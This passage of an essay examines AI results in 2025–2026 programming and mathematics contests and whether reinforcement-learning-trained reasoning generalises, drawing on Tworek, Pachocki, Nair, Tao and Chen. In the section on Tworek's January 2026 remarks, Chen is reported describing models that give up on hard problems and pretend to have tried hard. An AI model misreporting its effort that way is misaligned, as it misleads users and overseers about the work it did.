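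Unlike OpenAI in 2025, NVIDIA adapted its entry to the contest and published how it worked. The test-time strategy, GenCorrect, submits ten programs per problem, gives the subtask scores back to the model and has it write improved programs, for five rounds in all. For the live run, the team trained a large model on another model's solutions, had it write 1,000 candidates per problem in the last round, and used up to 760 GPUs. Five later runs without the contest-specific changes averaged 521.72. The lowest, 495.0, was slightly below Xu's score.

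Ficek and colleagues also tested a smaller model on the IOI 2025 problems after each stage. It scored 130 points at first, 280 after training on a stronger model's solutions, 291 after RL and 468 with GenCorrect. RL added little here, but this is weak evidence against OpenAI's emphasis on it, because the stronger model was a reasoning model and the smaller one may have already learned from its solutions much of what RL would have taught it.

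OpenAI and Google DeepMind do not appear to have announced results from IOI 2026. The next ICPC final has not yet been held. Dubai Media Office's *Dubai to host landmark 50th anniversary edition of the ICPC* gave its dates as 15–20 November 2026, but ICPC now lists it for 4–9 April 2027.

The best comparison for OpenAI is therefore its double win at the AtCoder finals in July 2026, an event it sponsored. In the algorithmic contest, its system scored 8,300 points, against 4,300 for the best human. It was stuck for hours on two of the five problems. Borys Minaiev, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, said those two were much harder than any AtCoder problem his team had seen, and that six months earlier the company's models could not have solved most of the set. The model was comparable to GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released that week. It still ran inside a small harness that scaled up test-time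 compute, a kind of help Brown had thought OpenAI might drop entirely.

The organisers of the heuristic contest chose a problem meant to favour people. Przemysław Dębiak, the Polish programmer who had beaten OpenAI's model there in 2025, told Understanding AI that humans would probably need at least a few more days to match its score. An agent that Sakana AI built on several leading models also won one of AtCoder's regular heuristic contests, beating all 804 human participants with $1,300 of computing.

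Released models can now solve some problems that defeat almost every strong contestant. 网易's *冠军熬到109分钟才过的题，GPT 12分钟交对，Claude先写暴力验自己* (2026), an article on a Chinese news portal, describes an informal test on a Codeforces problem from 21 November that only one of 519 contestants had solved. GPT-6.2 Astra returned a program after 12.5 minutes and Gemini 4 Neon after 15.5. Both programs matched a brute-force solution on 10,000 small tests, but the testers did not submit them to the official judge. Claude Opus 5.5 returned no solution on its first run, for which the testers had switched off its tools. Its output stopped at a command to write and run a brute-force program to check its conjecture.

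## Do the contest results show general reasoning ability?

The 2025 results show that OpenAI could train models to reason through hard, unfamiliar contest problems of several kinds, but not how far that ability extends beyond contests. After leaving OpenAI, Tworek argued that models trained this way generalise poorly.

### Three claims about generality

Three conclusions from the contest results are easy to confuse. The most modest is that one training method works across several contests. A stronger one is that skill at contests carries over to useful work. The strongest is that more of the same training will lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI).

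The smaller claims can be true even if the larger ones are false. The same method can train a different model for each task, and a model could do a lot of useful work but still fall short of AGI because it lacks an ability that this kind of training does not provide.

Tworek made the claim about the method firmly, and his July 2025 remark about a shared RL system described work he helped lead. He was more cautious about using the method for practical work. He expected RL to succeed in new fields wherever someone can evaluate the results, but this was a prediction, and he described o1 as good at puzzles and not much of a product.

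In October 2025, Tworek rejected the idea that pure RL was the only path to AGI, though he had earlier believed something close to it. According to 机器之心's *离开OpenAI和Google后，两位大模型核心负责人决定卷下一代架构* (2026), a Chinese account of an interview with him, he had been a convinced "RL maximalist" at OpenAI and thought in 2024 that AGI might arrive in 2025. He is not known to have said in 2025 that the contest results put AGI within reach of RL alone.

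### The case for generality

The contests require different things, from proofs that have to convince a reader to programs that only have to beat other approximate answers. Noam Brown said the model behind the IMO result was also the best model in the IOI entry. A model that had only learned techniques specific to one contest would not have done so well at another. The introduction to Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI's IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, an interview with Brown, Wei and Hsu, also describes their techniques as general-purpose ways of scaling test-time compute and handling tasks that are hard to verify.

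The problems were also new, so the models could not have memorised the answers. In OpenAI's podcast episode *AGI progress, surprising breakthroughs, and the road ahead* (2025), the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said he valued the olympiads because they require little knowledge but hours of hard thought, and because the large number of competitors provides good evidence that the problems are difficult. Earlier language models knew a lot but reasoned badly, so contests tested their reasoning more than their knowledge.

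Some experimental evidence suggests that RL helps skills transfer. Yue's *Rethinking LLM Reasoning* summarizes a 2025 study in which he and his colleagues compared two ways of training models on mathematics. Models that learned by imitating worked solutions transferred part of what they had learned to other reasoning tasks, but little to tasks that require no reasoning. Models trained by RL transferred their skills more broadly to both kinds of task. This favours RL over imitation, but it doesn't show how much olympiad training would help a model plan an experiment.

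### The case against

Contest tasks are similar in form even when their subjects differ. The statement is short and contains everything the contestant needs, the contestant knows that a solution exists, and a judge or a set of tests can determine whether an answer is right. A programmer at work, by contrast, may have to find out what the customer wants, read code that someone else wrote years ago, and start without knowing whether the problem has a good solution.

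Even if OpenAI trained no model for a particular contest, as it says, general training can include thousands of problems of the same kind. Human medallists practise on old problems too, so practice doesn't make a model's success any less real, but it does make a medal weaker evidence of general ability. A person who wins gold at the IOI can generally do many easier things as well, which may not be true of a model that has had far more practice at puzzles than at anything else.

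Pachocki made a similar point in the interview where he praised the olympiads. He said that rising benchmark scores reflected general improvement from GPT-1 to GPT-4, but that developers have since found efficient ways to train particular abilities. As a result, models can be much better at mathematics than at writing, and their mathematics scores are "no longer as representative of their overall intelligence". His view is somewhat more credible because he set OpenAI's research direction and had good reason to be proud of the scores.

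Ashvin Nair, who worked on o1 and o3 before joining the coding-tool company Cursor, went further in Latent Space's *[State of RL/Reasoning] IMO/IOI Gold, OpenAI o3/GPT-5, and Cursor Composer* (2025). He said little changed when AI reached IOI gold, though in 2022 he would have taken that result to mean that AI was solved and everyone could go on vacation. He found it suspicious that models could get a decent score at the IOI, which most programmers could not, yet still struggled to automate most programming jobs.

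His explanation was that RL, as developers now apply it to language models, can make a model the best in the world at the tasks it trains on but doesn't generalise far beyond them. He also thought researchers collectively make many small decisions that favour the benchmarks they care about most. He had seen this happen in academic RL between 2017 and 2022, when the field seemed to be making great progress with methods that few people use today. The interviewer objected that OpenAI had not cheated and had simply scaled test-time compute. Nair agreed that it wasn't cheating but still thought the benchmarks had shaped the research.

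Nair concluded that developers should bring economically useful tasks into RL training. That is roughly Cursor's business, so he has a stake in the conclusion. His conclusion is compatible with Tworek's claim about a shared method, because a method can work in many fields and still need separate training for each.

### Evidence that would separate the two readings

The most direct test would be for OpenAI to train two copies of a model in the same way, except that one copy's RL would include no contest-style problems. If that copy still reached gold-medal level, its ability must have come from something broader than contest practice. If the copy with contest training also became better than the other copy at diagnosing a failed experiment or planning a large project, contest skill would have carried over to those tasks.

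Testers could also give the exact model that entered a contest tasks that drop the contest-like features one at a time, such as by making the goal vague, delaying the feedback, or including problems that have no solution. If its performance declined gradually, that would suggest general ability, while a collapse after the first change would suggest a narrow one. OpenAI does not appear to have published either kind of test for its 2025 contest models. o3's gain on SWE-bench is only a partial substitute, because those tasks are also graded automatically.

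### What Tworek said in January 2026

Tworek left OpenAI to pursue risky basic research that he thought was no longer possible there. The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled* summarizes what he told Core Memory. He had expected scaling RL to lead directly to AGI, but RL had proved less powerful than he once believed. He now thought AGI also required multimodal perception (taking in images and sound as well as text) and continual learning (a model learning while people use it). He still expected AGI by 2029.

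He also discussed RL on the podcast Unsupervised Learning. According to the summary in Stellar Moments' *Jerry Tworek on Why Static Models Will Never Be AGI* (2026), he regarded the gains from scaling as predictable, since models become good at the skills developers train them on with RL. Performance outside the training tasks was "probably not that great". He thought RL might still be at an early stage and generalise at larger scale, or the field might need something new. He leaned towards the second explanation without ruling out the first.

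Tworek also complained about how current models handle failure. "If they fail, you get kind of hopeless pretty quickly," he said, as quoted in The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher says current AI models can't learn from mistakes*. The user can paste in an error message or rephrase the request, but the model has no good way to update its internal knowledge. Tworek would not call a model AGI unless it could work through difficulties and get itself unstuck.

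The contests show some ability to recover from errors, but they don't answer Tworek's objection that the model learns nothing lasting from them. o3 found mistakes by testing its own programs, but it corrected them within a single attempt, which doesn't require any lasting change to the model. OpenAI's ICPC system solved its hardest problem on the ninth submission. OpenAI did not say whether the eight rejections helped the system or whether it simply moved on to other programs it had already written.

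OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2026) is a transcript of a March discussion between Terence Tao and Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer. One speaker, apparently Chen, described models that try a couple of ideas on a hard problem, decide it is too difficult and pretend to have tried hard. He said preventing this takes a lot of reinforcement learning, applied in the right way. Chen seems to think more training can stop models from giving up, whereas Tworek suspected that this would require a different kind of system.

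### Core Automation and the August 2026 interviews

Tworek then founded a company, Core Automation, based on his later view. It aims to be the most automated AI lab and is working on learning methods beyond pretraining and RL, according to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation*. It also wants to find designs that scale better than the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's leading language models. Axios (2026) reported in August that the company was seeking up to $500 million. Tworek therefore has a financial interest in the claim that current methods fall short, though he was already making it in January, before he founded the company.

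Tworek makes the version of his argument that applies most directly to contests in an interview that he and his co-founder Rohan Anil gave to 机器之心. He argues that training tasks and benchmarks are often closely matched, because researchers decide which ability they want, build training tasks for it and then test the model on similar tasks. The scores rise, but users' problems are vaguer and combine in ways that nobody prepared for. When the model fails, people at the lab collect the failures and train it again, because it doesn't learn from them on its own.

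Tworek thinks the existing remedies are inadequate. A model can use new information in its prompt, but loses it when the conversation ends. Developers can also keep training the model on new data, but this is expensive and can damage skills it already has. He wants to build learning into the architecture.

He also thinks RL covers only some of the ways people learn from experience. A footballer adjusts each kick after seeing where the last one went, which is much like RL. Someone learning mathematics may read definitions and think about them until the ideas connect, without any external reward.

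Anil, who had helped lead pretraining for Google's Gemini models, criticised the transformer for a different reason. A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers, usually about a hundred at most, before it produces the next token. A chain of thought gets around this limit because each new token brings another pass through the layers. Anil considers this a slow, inefficient workaround for a design that does too few steps of computation in each pass. If he is right, the long reasoning that won medals in 2025 worked but was inefficient.

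In *前OpenAI研究副总裁：人类研究员的时间还剩2年*, 许 printed part of another interview, in which Tworek called the transformer the bottleneck to faster progress. The headline gives human researchers two years, but in the transcript Tworek said he thought they would remain important to AI research for "at least" two more years. At Core Automation, people still supply most of the ideas and agents carry them out. He said the agents are very good at following clear instructions but weak at open-ended exploration, and that no model understands the field as deeply as a person who has studied it for ten years.

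According to The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*, Pachocki agrees that continual learning is "the key" but says OpenAI is already building it. The two men disagree mainly about whether the leading labs are on course to achieve it.

### Did Tworek change his mind?

Tworek says he revised his expectations of RL, but most of his 2025 remarks on the contests are compatible with his later view. One RL system can train several skills even if none of them transfers much to other tasks. His October 2025 argument that RL works wherever someone can supply a feedback signal also fits his later view, since in January he still said that models become good at whatever developers train them to do.

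The 2026 interviews change how one should understand "general-purpose". A model can be general because its training covered many fields, or because it can handle fields its training left out. Tworek's 2025 comments did not distinguish between the two, and a reader could easily have taken him to mean the second sense. His later statements support only the first sense. He may have held this view all along, but he did not express it when he commented on the contests.

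### Research results from 2026

Open problems in mathematics are a different kind of test from contest problems, which contestants know someone has already solved. In the March discussion that OpenAI published, Tao said that AI tools had solved perhaps 20 or 30 of the thousand or so problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, with fairly little human supervision. The solved problems had been neglected and had almost no earlier literature. AI had not yet really helped with the Erdős problems that had received the most attention.

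So by March AI tools could solve some problems whose answers nobody knew. But as with contest tasks, mathematicians could check the solutions, often with the help of other AI tools and formal verification. Tao expected the fastest progress where answers are easy to verify. He thought a new theory, definition or strategy would be a harder case, because only a human expert could give an informed opinion of it.

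Checking proofs was already difficult in First Proof, an experiment in which participants generated proofs with AI tools. According to Tao, some of the proofs were terrible, others were quite good, and a couple differed from the official ones. But nobody had an effective way to judge how new or interesting each proof was.

In his August interview, Tworek drew on his own experience to assess how well agents do AI research. According to the transcript 许 printed, he said their ideas can be creative but are usually of very low quality. He gave no measurements, and his company depends on the view that today's models fall short.

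Tao's experience in mathematics was similar, though. He gave AI routine proofs and calculations but had not yet found it useful at the deepest level of solving a problem. Chen stressed that the models had started making fewer mistakes over the previous year, so people could trust them to work alone for longer.

This evidence cannot show what the 2025 contest results proved by themselves. The AI tools that solved Erdős's problems were not necessarily the models that entered the contests, and their developers may have trained them directly on research mathematics. If so, the solutions are what we would expect from Tworek's later view that models become good at what they train on; otherwise, they are evidence that reasoning generalises better than he thought. The weak ideas that Tworek saw from agents in 2026 don't show how general the 2025 models were either, because he was describing different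 systems doing different work. Only tests of the contest models on work unlike contests could settle that question.
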